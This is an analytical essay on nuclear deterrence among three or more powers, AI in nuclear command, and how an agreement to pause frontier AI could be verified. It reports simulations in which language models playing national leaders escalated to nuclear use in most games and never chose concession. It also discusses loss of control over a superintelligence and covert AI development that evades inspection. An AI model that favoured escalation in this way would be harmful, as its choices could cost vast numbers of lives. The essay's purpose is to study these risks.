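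Iklé also asked how one accidental explosion would affect people's belief in deterrence. *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age*, an Arms Control Wonk article, quotes his view that it would force leaders to promise a fundamental change in policy. Michael Krepon, who wrote the article, expected many people to rally around deterrence and missile defences instead, and was less sure that they would rally around treaties. Both reactions are plausible, though the one Iklé predicted might be short-lived if the explosion killed few people.

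### AI in warning and command

Partial automation of nuclear command is older than modern AI. The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was designed to let officers in a bunker launch missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. AI could still influence such decisions by interpreting sensor data or drafting the options a leader sees.

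An essay reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is not enough in this setting, because decision-makers need assurances about the worst case. Software trained on ordinary launches might work well for years and then raise a false alarm because of an unusual alignment of sun and clouds, as the Soviet satellites did. AI might give leaders more time by sorting data faster. But if the same software interpreted both satellite and radar data, one error could affect both, and radar confirmation would then be much weaker evidence than in the earlier table.

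Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of invented nuclear powers in 21 games simulating nuclear crises. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

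A deadline made one model, GPT-5.2, far more aggressive. It won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a time limit. The simulation also replaced some moves at random with more violent ones, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less violent move and the simulation replaced it.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the answers about escalation, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per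 cent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Nuclear choices were about three times as common when the model advised North Korea as when it advised the United States, which could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine.

The design of the game may explain much of the gap between 95 and 2 per cent. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis in which the models set their own aims and described their moves freely, and the models avoided war. When they told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. The researchers ran only a few games of each kind, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

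None of these experiments can predict how a real crisis would go. Payne chose the accident rate himself, so it does not show how often real command systems fail. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions for comparison, and nobody has data on how leaders behave once a nuclear war has begun. The studies also did not test the arrangement that the seven governments' promises allow, in which a model advises and a human decides. Its effect would depend on how often a president with less than ten minutes to decide overrules the model's advice.

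## Deterrence among three or more nuclear powers

Most theories of nuclear deterrence date from a time when two countries had nearly all the weapons. China's build-up is changing that. If China continues at its present pace, US intelligence expects it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to Weaver and Woolf's *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment*. That is roughly as many as the United States had planned to deploy, and Russia will probably still deploy more than either country.

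### Why three states cannot all have parity

During the Cold War the superpowers eventually accepted parity, or roughly equal forces. With three powers, a cautious government may want as many weapons as both its rivals together, in case they combine against it. Let A, B and C be the sizes of the three arsenals. If the first state insists on A = B + C and the second on B = A + C, replacing B in the first equation gives A = A + 2C, so C must be zero, which means two states can both have this kind of parity only if the third disarms.

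In January 2026 Russia had a stockpile of 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the American and Chinese stockpiles combined, which came to 4,320. To match Russia and China combined, the United States would need 5,020. Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China, and the United States would need 6,260. Each step adds China's 620 warheads again, so the process has no end. Russia's narrow lead over the other two will disappear if China keeps building. The US Army War College's *Nuclear Deterrence* observes that any one of the three is now much less likely to have more weapons than the other two combined.

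Lowther and Cimbala want the United States to pursue parity with Russia and China. If all three countries had 1,500 warheads, for example, each would match either rival alone but have half as many as the other two combined.

### How many warheads retaliation requires

A state that relies on retaliation needs enough weapons to strike back after an attack, which can be fewer than its enemies have. Suppose a government facing two rivals wants 100 surviving warheads for each. It needs all 200 because firing everything at one attacker would leave nothing to deter the other.

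| Situation | Survivors wanted | Share that survives | Arsenal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 100 | 20% | 500 |
| Two rivals, one attacks | 200 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Two rivals attack together | 200 | 10% | 2,000 |

The last row assumes that a joint attack destroys half of what would have survived an attack by one rival. Greg Weaver, who wrote the force-requirements half of the two-peer report, doubts that this is true of American forces today. Russia and China will each have enough warheads to hit everything that either can now target, so a second attacker would destroy little more. Neither can reliably find submarines at sea. An American missile submarine carries about ninety warheads, so three undetected submarines would carry more than the 200 warheads in the example.

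New sensors could change this by narrowing down a submarine's position to a small area of sea, which an attacker could then cover with nuclear explosions. This would use up many warheads, so two attackers together might have enough when one would not.

The requirement grows much faster if a government also wants to be able to destroy its rivals' weapons before they are fired, a strategy called counterforce. China has recently built more than 300 missile silos. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, supporters of a larger American force argue that the United States must be able to threaten these silos and Russia's forces at the same time, partly to limit the damage it would suffer in a war. A War on the Rocks article estimates that this would take well over 2,000 or 2,500 warheads and bring little benefit, because both countries also have mobile missiles that are hard to find, and China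 has developed decoy launchers.

Acton (2025), in *Optimal Deterrence*, blames counterforce, the targeting of an adversary's nuclear forces, for much of the danger of a new arms race. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* traces the need for a large arsenal to a US rule against deliberately targeting civilians, even in retaliation for a major nuclear attack. If planners cannot target cities, they need enough weapons left after an attack to destroy hundreds of hardened military sites. The brief suggests reconsidering the rule. Dropping it could reduce the number of weapons needed, but only by making the mass killing of civilians part of the plan. Legal scholars disagree on whether the law allows this.

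Glaser, Acton and Fetter, in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023), consider the present U.S. force sufficient. Weaver thinks the United States may need more warheads than New START allowed, but probably not as many as Russia and China have combined. The disagreement is mostly about what the weapons are for. Another rival adds fairly few targets if the weapons only have to survive and retaliate, but if they have to destroy silos, each new silo a rival builds increases the number of warheads needed.

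The number of warheads each government decides it needs also affects how many the others want. Suppose each state wants a basic reserve of 200 warheads, plus k more for every warhead its rivals have. Two identical states will settle at 200/(1 − k) warheads each, and three at 200/(1 − 2k).

| k | Two states settle at | Three states settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 each | 200 each |
| 0.25 | 267 each | 400 each |
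| 0.4 | 333 each | 1,000 each |
| 0.5 | 400 each | No limit |

A state with well-hidden submarines can keep k, the number of warheads it adds for each one a rival adds, near zero. A state that aims two warheads at every enemy silo has a k of 2 if each silo holds a single-warhead missile, and 0.2 if each missile carries ten. A k low enough for two rivals' arsenals to level off may still produce an open-ended race among three, although real governments eventually run out of money or change their plans.

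### Is stable deterrence among three impossible?

In *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, Cioffi-Revilla (2024) claims that no level of armament can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, which reduces the problem to one with two sides. Starting from Wohlstetter's "delicate balance of terror", he considers even two-sided deterrence fundamentally unstable, though second-strike forces and arms control make it less so. He thinks weapons alone cannot reduce the instability among three or more sides, and he proposes combining military, political and diplomatic strategies that together would work as a stronger international security regime.

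The claim is true or false depending on what "stable" means.

| Meaning of "stable" | Can three separate states achieve it? |
|---|---|
| No state has fewer weapons than the other two together | No, unless all have none |
| No state wants more weapons after seeing the others' arsenals | Yes, if each reacts weakly enough |
| Neither one rival nor two together can attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation | Yes, if enough weapons survive |

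A simple case establishes the last row. If three states each have 300 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, a state attacked by one or both of the others can still send at least 100 warheads to each attacker. So if stability means only assured retaliation, some levels of armament provide it, and the claim needs a further premise. That premise might be that two attackers could always find the submarines, or that nobody would believe a threat to fight two nuclear powers at once. Both are possible, but they are claims about technology and psychology that arithmetic cannot prove.

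Two alliances also provide less safety than the exception suggests, because each member has to trust its partner to stay, and the balance changes if one switches sides. The stronger regime would probably have to begin modestly. Amy Woolf, in her half of the two-peer report, finds that stability talks and risk-reduction measures could help the United States, Russia and China make nuclear use less likely, but that the three are unlikely to negotiate limits on the size of their forces. She points out that Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their deployed weapons only after their political relations had improved.

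*Asymmetric Core*, a 2026 abstract from Air University, makes a second claim of impossibility. In game theory, the core is the set of agreements that no group of players could improve on by leaving and acting together. The abstract concludes that when there are three major nuclear powers, weaker regional ones "empty the Core" and make simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible.

The core is empty, for example, when three players divide 100 coins and any two can outvote the third. A division is stable only if every pair already has at least 100 coins between them. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 300, which counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 150 coins. They have only 100, so some pair can always do better by voting for a different division.

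The abstract does not give the payoffs of the possible coalitions or a proof, so its result is only a claim for now. Even a valid proof would not show that deterrence fails. In the coin game, an empty core means the players always have a reason to bargain again. Nuclear powers might change partners endlessly without any of them finding it worthwhile to attack.

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reaches a related result using a model in which countries cannot form a stable network of alliances on military grounds alone, whatever their strengths and nuclear capabilities. The paper concludes that trade, or something else outside the military balance, must explain why real alliances are as dense and lasting as they are. This is a reason not to rely on weapons to hold alliances together, but the model covers coalitions and does not address whether a single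 state's submarines deter an attack on it.

### One defender and two challengers

A third power does not take part in every crisis. In *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, written for the US command in charge of nuclear forces, Astorino-Courtois (2021) concludes that the basic logic of deterrence is the same with three powers. But planners now face four kinds of problem instead of one. If China threatened Taiwan, for example, Russia might be uninvolved, or it might watch for a chance to profit. It might also be in a separate confrontation with the United States over Ukraine, and Washington would then have to keep Russia and China from coordinating. She warns that treating every crisis as a three-way conflict could provoke the escalation it was meant to prevent.

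Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, modelled the opportunistic case, in which the second challenger acts only after the first has upset the peace. The game goes as follows:

1. Challenger 1 makes a demand or leaves things as they are.
2. If there is a demand, the Defender complies or resists.
3. If the Defender complies, Challenger 2 may make a demand of its own, which the Defender accepts or fights.
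4. If the Defender resists, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. If it presses on, Challenger 2 joins the conflict or stays out.

Zagare considers four types of Defender and three types of each challenger, giving 36 combinations. When all three players know one another's preferences, deterrence fails in ten of them. In six, the Defender would rather give in than fight, and Challenger 1 would press on whatever Challenger 2 did. In the other four, Challenger 1 is "cautious" and presses on only because it expects Challenger 2 to join. Challenger 2 therefore makes the difference between success and failure in only four of the 36 combinations. Zagare concludes that a defender should concentrate on the challenger that moves first, even if it is the weaker of the two, because the other cannot exploit a crisis that never starts.

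The types need not be equally common, so four in 36 is not a probability. Zagare says a defender should pay more attention to the second challenger if cautious first challengers are common. The result also assumes that a defender willing to fight the first challenger alone would rather fight both than give in, an assumption he says needs further study.

Suppose we drop that assumption, so that the Defender would fight one challenger but not two. Deterrence then depends on whether Challenger 2 would join. If Challenger 2 is sure to stay out, the Defender will resist, so even a determined Challenger 1 prefers peace to war. If Challenger 2 is sure to join, the Defender will give in, so Challenger 1 makes its demand.

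The United States may be such a defender. Weaver writes that US defence strategy assumes one major war at a time, and that a second would leave the country short of transport, bombers, tanker aircraft and air defences. He advises the United States and its allies to build up conventional forces for both Europe and Asia. Failing that, he would rely more on nuclear weapons against a Chinese attack in Asia, where an invasion fleet heading for Taiwan would be especially vulnerable to them. A third power may therefore make nuclear use more likely by stretching a rival's conventional forces, even if the nuclear balance stays the same.

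When the players are unsure of one another's preferences, war between the Defender and Challenger 1 becomes possible, and the second challenger has the most influence if the other two are only moderately likely to fight. In *Two Against One*, the journal version of the study, Zagare (2024) identifies a danger zone just before and just after a rising challenger reaches parity with the defender. Based on the estimate of 1,500 Chinese warheads, this period could fall in the mid-2030s, although Zagare's parity covers capabilities in general, not just warheads.

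Zagare's model does not directly contradict Cioffi-Revilla's claim, because it assumes that every threat would hurt the challenger enough to make it prefer peace to conflict. Cioffi-Revilla doubts that any level of armament can guarantee this against several adversaries. Zagare also leaves out the case of two challengers that attack as allies, because he holds that existing two-sided theory already covers it.

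### How one rivalry disturbs another

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, argues that every new nuclear power brings more unknowns into deterrence (Payne, 2022, in *Multilateral Deterrence*). The number of pairs of states is a rough guide to how quickly these unknowns multiply: two states make one pair, three make three, and nine make 36. Many of these pairs have no quarrel, but a weapon that a government buys with one rival in mind can alarm another.

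The United States has 44 missile interceptors in Alaska and California, which successive governments have justified mainly by the threat from North Korea. They could not stop a Russian attack, but early in this century China had only about twenty missiles in silos that could reach the American mainland. If a tenth of them survived a first strike, two missiles would face 44 interceptors. With 300 more silos, all filled, about 32 missiles would survive at the same rate. A Chinese planner might therefore want the new silos because of defences built against North Korea. American planners then want more warheads to aim at the silos, which gives Russian planners a reason to add their own, because they cannot know where the American warheads would go. With New START gone, no treaty prevents the United States or Russia from adding these warheads.

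It is uncertain how much of China's build-up this explains. Weaver considers the motives of China's leaders unclear. The leaders may want more freedom to threaten nuclear use in a regional war, or simply great-power status.

In the 1990s, *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* examined how American and Russian defences would affect the temptation to strike first when several other states had nuclear weapons. In calculations of this kind, defences are stabilising if they are strong against a small third power but weak against the other large one. The calculations assume fixed arsenals, but the third power can respond to the defences by enlarging its own.

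Alliances can bring more countries into a conflict. The United States has promised to defend South Korea, China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and Russia signed one in 2024. A war in Korea could therefore involve four nuclear-armed states. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) reports that China, Russia and some countries of the Global South say American nuclear guarantees undermine both non-proliferation and strategic stability. But without such guarantees, Japan and South Korea might well build their own bombs. That would replace a risk of escalation through alliances with more independent nuclear powers.

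China, India and Pakistan form another chain of rivalries. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton that India had a nuclear-armed state on its border, meaning China, which had also helped Pakistan. Pakistan held its own tests seventeen days after India's first. India has since developed the Agni-V, a missile that can fly more than 5,000 km, far enough to reach China's eastern cities and much farther than India needs against Pakistan. In 2024 India tested it with several warheads. A larger Indian force could threaten Pakistan's bases too. Pakistan tested its own multi-warhead missile in 2017 and said it needed one to overcome Indian missile defences.

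American missiles in the Pacific can therefore affect Pakistani planning through China and India, although the effect weakens at each step. India shows that a state can refuse to join an arms race. It has 190 warheads against 790 for China and Pakistan together, and it has not tried to match them. It relies on the threat of retaliation and has put some of its missiles on submarines.

### Blaming the wrong state

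A country with only one nuclear-armed enemy has an obvious suspect if it suffers a nuclear attack, but a country with several may retaliate against an innocent one. In the 1950s strategists began to worry about "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately provokes a war between two others.

Warning satellites can trace a missile launch to its origin, so an attacker can hardly hide that it fired a missile from its own territory. The victim would find it harder to tell who fired a missile from a submarine in the open ocean, hid a bomb in a ship, or disabled a warning satellite. Scientists can learn a good deal about a bomb from its radioactive debris, but the analysis takes time.

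The victim of a nuclear explosion will probably suspect the country with which it is already in a crisis. Suppose A is close to war with B and, before seeing any evidence, thinks B nine times as likely as C to be behind an explosion. A then finds debris that one of C's bombs would be three times as likely to produce as one of B's. The odds are still nine to three that B did it, so A will be 75 per cent sure that B is responsible. Evidence that correctly points towards C can therefore leave B as the main suspect.

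This does not make an anonymous attack attractive. If A is sure to retaliate against someone and picks C one time in four, C faces a 25 per cent chance of devastation, and a chance just above 1 per cent was enough to deter the attacker with ordinary aims. The danger is greater with accidents and non-nuclear attacks, where the real culprit either did not choose to act or expected milder consequences. B is also in danger, and may attack first if it thinks it is about to be punished for something it did not do.

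In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a village in Poland, a NATO member, near the Ukrainian border. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russia. Within a day, NATO and Polish leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. They had time to find out because the damage was small and nobody thought more missiles were on the way.

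A missile's path can also mislead a third country about its target. American land-based missiles fired at China or North Korea would fly over Russia, and for some minutes Russian officers might be unable to tell that their country was not the target. The United States could avoid this by using submarines or bombers. It could also warn Moscow, but this would help only if Moscow believed the warning.

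### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. Leaders often start conventional wars because they expect to win with acceptable losses. They cannot expect this if even a few nuclear warheads might reach their cities. Waltz therefore thought that a new nuclear power would need only a small force to deter attack, since an attacker could never be sure of having found every bomb. He also thought that rulers would guard such dangerous weapons carefully because they want to stay in power. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and bring stability.

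Scott Sagan, whose research on accidents cast doubt on the safety of American forces, replied that Waltz had described rational states, while organisations with their own habits and interests manage the weapons. He argued that military officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, so new nuclear states with weak civilian control may attack before a rival's arsenal is ready. These states may also not protect their own forces properly. The US Air Force kept its bombers on exposed bases in the early 1950s until civilian analysts, including Wohlstetter, pressed for changes. New arsenals may also have poor safeguards against accidents and unauthorised use, and each additional nuclear state adds its own risk.

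Waltz and Sagan both cited India and Pakistan as evidence for their views. In 1999, a year after the two countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India recaptured most of the heights in about two months of fighting, which probably killed a thousand or more people. Waltz emphasized that the fighting stayed limited. Indian aircraft, for example, were under orders not to cross the line. Sagan gave more weight to the fact that the war happened at all, since Pakistani officers had apparently expected their new weapons to protect them from a large Indian response.

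The two interpretations fit together in the stability–instability paradox. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes this paradox as the idea that stability at the nuclear level makes lower levels of conflict less stable. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer starting a smaller conflict.

Much of the disagreement is about whether nuclear weapons prevent more harm by making states cautious than they cause through escalation. Suppose two hostile states without nuclear weapons have a 2 per cent chance of war each year, and a war would kill a million people. With nuclear weapons, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but some wars become nuclear and kill twenty million each, while the rest still kill a million. Nuclear weapons then reduce expected deaths as long as fewer than about 16 per cent of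 wars become nuclear. Accidents in peacetime would lower that threshold. Sagan disagreed with Waltz's view that the true share was close to zero.

Zagare objects that the theory behind Waltz's optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons can support almost any conclusion, because it is inconsistent about whether leaders are rational. Others who start from the same assumptions oppose that spread. Zagare opposes proliferation on the basis of his own theory, and he thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil.

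### Counting wars between nuclear-armed states

Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) examined more than 400 international crises since 1918. Crises that involved nuclear-armed states tended to be less violent, and war became less likely as the number of such states rose. This supports Waltz and is directly relevant to the effect of a third nuclear power. But few crises have involved three nuclear-armed states, and those states may have avoided the most dangerous crises.

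Robert Rauchhaus (2009) studied pairs of states in each year from 1885 to 2000. He found that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were far less likely to go to war than other pairs, but took more risks in smaller disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more likely to go to war.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) disputed most of this. They noted that earlier results implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight, an implausibly large effect. Standard methods can produce such numbers when one group has no recorded wars, because they push that group's estimated risk towards zero. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear-armed pairs and other pairs in either wars or smaller conflicts. Pairs with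 only one nuclear-armed state had more small conflicts but not more wars. Bell and Miller attributed the additional conflicts to new nuclear powers widening their interests and getting into disputes with countries they had previously left alone.

The sample is too small to reveal much, so "no significant difference" does not mean that nuclear weapons have no effect. If we date Israel's bomb to about 1967 and the others to their first tests, all the nuclear-armed pairs had together accumulated about 1,600 years by 2026. At a yearly risk of war of one in a thousand per pair, the chance of no more than one war in that time is about 50 per cent. There has been one, if we count Kargil. The record would look much the same whether nuclear weapons had prevented several wars or none. Many of the pairs, such as Britain and France, would have stayed at peace anyway.

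Studies of pairs also have trouble capturing the chain reactions that make a third power important. They record China and India as one case and India and Pakistan as another, and usually analyse them separately. If Pakistan built more warheads in response to an Indian missile meant for use against China, this would appear in the data only if a conflict followed, and then only as a dispute between India and Pakistan.

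## Whether an AI agreement could survive one secret developer

Arms control has mostly limited countable objects that take years to build. Researchers now propose that rival states agree to limit or pause frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. They worry mainly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task. If one state secretly built it while the others kept to a pause, that state might gain power over the others or lose control of the AI.

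Most of these proposals would limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves, and the finished weights are stored as a computer file.

### How chips compare with uranium

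Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those express doubt that governments could simply copy the agency, citing its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly, and the lack of any shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the analogy is still useful because it provides concepts and warnings about what failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The review cannot show how well the analogy holds, because it included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, which left out critics who thought the comparison not worth making in detail.

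| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips in large numbers |
| What inspectors can see | Material they can weigh and measure | Data centres and power use, but not easily the purpose of a computation |
| Separation from civilian use | Enrichment plants also make reactor fuel, but stand apart from other industry | The same chips serve customers, researchers and armed forces |
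| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them almost for free |
| Capable actors | Nine states | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Margin | Wide under high limits, narrow near zero | Unknown, and narrow if a short lead is decisive |

According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for treating chips like uranium because chips are physical and few companies can make them, but they also saw two limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. And nuclear technology has no counterpart to the release of a trained model's weights. A state that steals a bomb design still needs 25 kg of uranium-235, whereas a state that steals the weights has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it.

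Some developers release their models' weights for free. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general ability (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which would make it the best open-weight model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about twelve points does not translate directly into months, but it means that a secret developer anywhere could start from a published model not very far behind the best. A pause agreed later could not recall that model.

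Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. A company could therefore break an agreement without its government's knowledge. If that government denied involvement, a rival government would have to decide whether to believe it, as it would after an unauthorised launch.

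Inspectors also have no instrument for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Under the INF Treaty, they could identify a banned Soviet missile by its pattern of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a trained model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Negotiators therefore have to limit something inspectors can measure and hope that it tracks the danger closely enough.

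### What a count of chips can prove

Proposals for AI agreements usually limit the total number of calculations in a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as a possible first ceiling. The time a run takes is the total divided by the chips' combined speed. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips need more than nine months. Inspectors who know where the chips are, and roughly how busy they are, can therefore rule out large secret runs without reading any code.

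How much secret development inspectors can rule out depends on how many AI chips they cannot account for. If a country has a million of these chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent, the missing 10,000 are enough to break the agreement's limit in a month. If they account for 99.9 per cent, a violator using the missing 1,000 would need most of a year, which gives inspectors that long to notice.

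But the same ability takes fewer calculations every year, because researchers keep finding better training methods. If the requirement halves each year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ calculations will take an eighth as many in three years, and the violator's 1,000 chips will finish in five weeks. The ceiling has to fall at the same rate to keep limiting models to the same ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, want an expert panel to lower the ceiling whenever tests show models doing as well with less compute. They would also build limits into the chips and keep a world registry of chips, though they accept that the hardware is not ready.

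*Nuclear arms control verification and lessons for AI treaties* (Baker 2023) is the most hopeful of the works on this problem that Hatz discusses. On Hatz's account, Baker thinks governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled. They would have to concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Developing them in advance may be the harder part, because an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to verify a nuclear test ban, and AI changes much faster than bombs did.

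Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, makes the case against easy verification. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. They could still train whatever they liked. He expects even this to run into a loop:

1. Inspectors ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The answers also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its compute and which sites do secret work.
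2. The inspected state, fearing this, provides less information.
3. The other state is then less sure that its rival is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
5. A stricter standard requires more intrusive inspection, which increases the original fear.

The first two steps are the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. Daley adds that AI makes this trade-off worse. Software that can find a hidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, so a state that hands over data today has to worry about what a rival's future software will learn from it.

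The fourth step has a precedent in the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

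Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and that let the inspected state check what information left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile government.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Daley accepts that a large training run is a visible industrial operation, and Baker's claim is conditional. They disagree mainly over whether governments would grant the access that verification needs. Daley's loop is plausible but has not been measured, and it need not end in failure. In 1963 it ended in a narrower treaty. A narrow AI agreement might cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can find, but a determined violator could still do some work in smaller ones.

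Timing may be a bigger problem than access. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished it and copied the weights, they can report it but are too late to warn of it. By contrast, a reactor that inspectors find late may still be years from producing a bomb.

### Would a secret developer gain by it?

The rule for deterring a cheater assumed that cheating pays if nobody notices. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny this for superintelligence. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race for it, and argue that these beliefs are reasons not to. The argument has five premises:

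1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A race would risk a major war, because the state that was losing might attack the leader's project before it was finished.
4. It would also risk loss of control. Only a very sudden jump in ability could give such an advantage, and a sudden jump leaves no time to develop controls.
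5. Even a superintelligence under control would give the few people who ran it power over their own country, which could end liberal democracy.

The first premise may be false. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. But a government could still race for a large but not decisive advantage, or for economic growth or prestige, and the later premises are much weaker for such a government. The argument therefore applies only to those who believe in a decisive advantage.

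The second premise is hard for governments to meet. Overconfidence can make a ruler underestimate the chance of retaliation, and it can also make him trust too much in his engineers' abilities. Each government must also believe that the other sees the danger.

One objection to the third premise is that attacking a nuclear-armed state could bring immediate disaster, while the threat from its AI project lies in the future and may never materialise. A rival might prefer to spy and keep pace. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival could limit its attack, for example to cyber operations, and that if spying works, the leader gains little by racing. But a government could still hope that its rival will neither steal enough to keep pace nor dare to attack.

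The fourth premise can also be a reason to build superintelligence first. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may think the safest superintelligence is the one it builds itself. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if inspection, for example, reduced the 20 per cent to below 10.

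The weakness of the fifth premise is that the people deciding whether to race may be the ones who would hold the power. The end of liberal democracy also does not worry a government that doesn't practice it, though China's leaders might fear that whoever ran the project could replace them.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from the five premises that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The table in their paper gives 2 to the state that holds back alone and 0 to its rival, but their text requires the reverse.) Which dilemma the states face then depends on what a state gets by racing alone.

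| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must seem |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 11% |
| 9 | above 50% |
| 12 | no likelihood is enough |

In the first row, even poor inspections would keep the peace, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect. They also expect it to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones, and a state could keep its military computing elsewhere. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. In the last row, trust doesn't help, and the agreement needs inspectors and a penalty.

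### A pause with a shrinking response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes the harder case, in which a country gains most by racing alone, and asks how long two countries could keep up a pause if either might secretly break it.

The model starts when the leading country has AI that can do the programming part of AI research. The other country, the follower, is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, but because of diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year.

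In the first case, the leader stops alone. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

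Now suppose both countries pause for 36 months. They stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the later a follower secretly resumes, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. The leader's response window is this catch-up time, minus any time it needs to restart its own programme.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Would both countries pay for them? |
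|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

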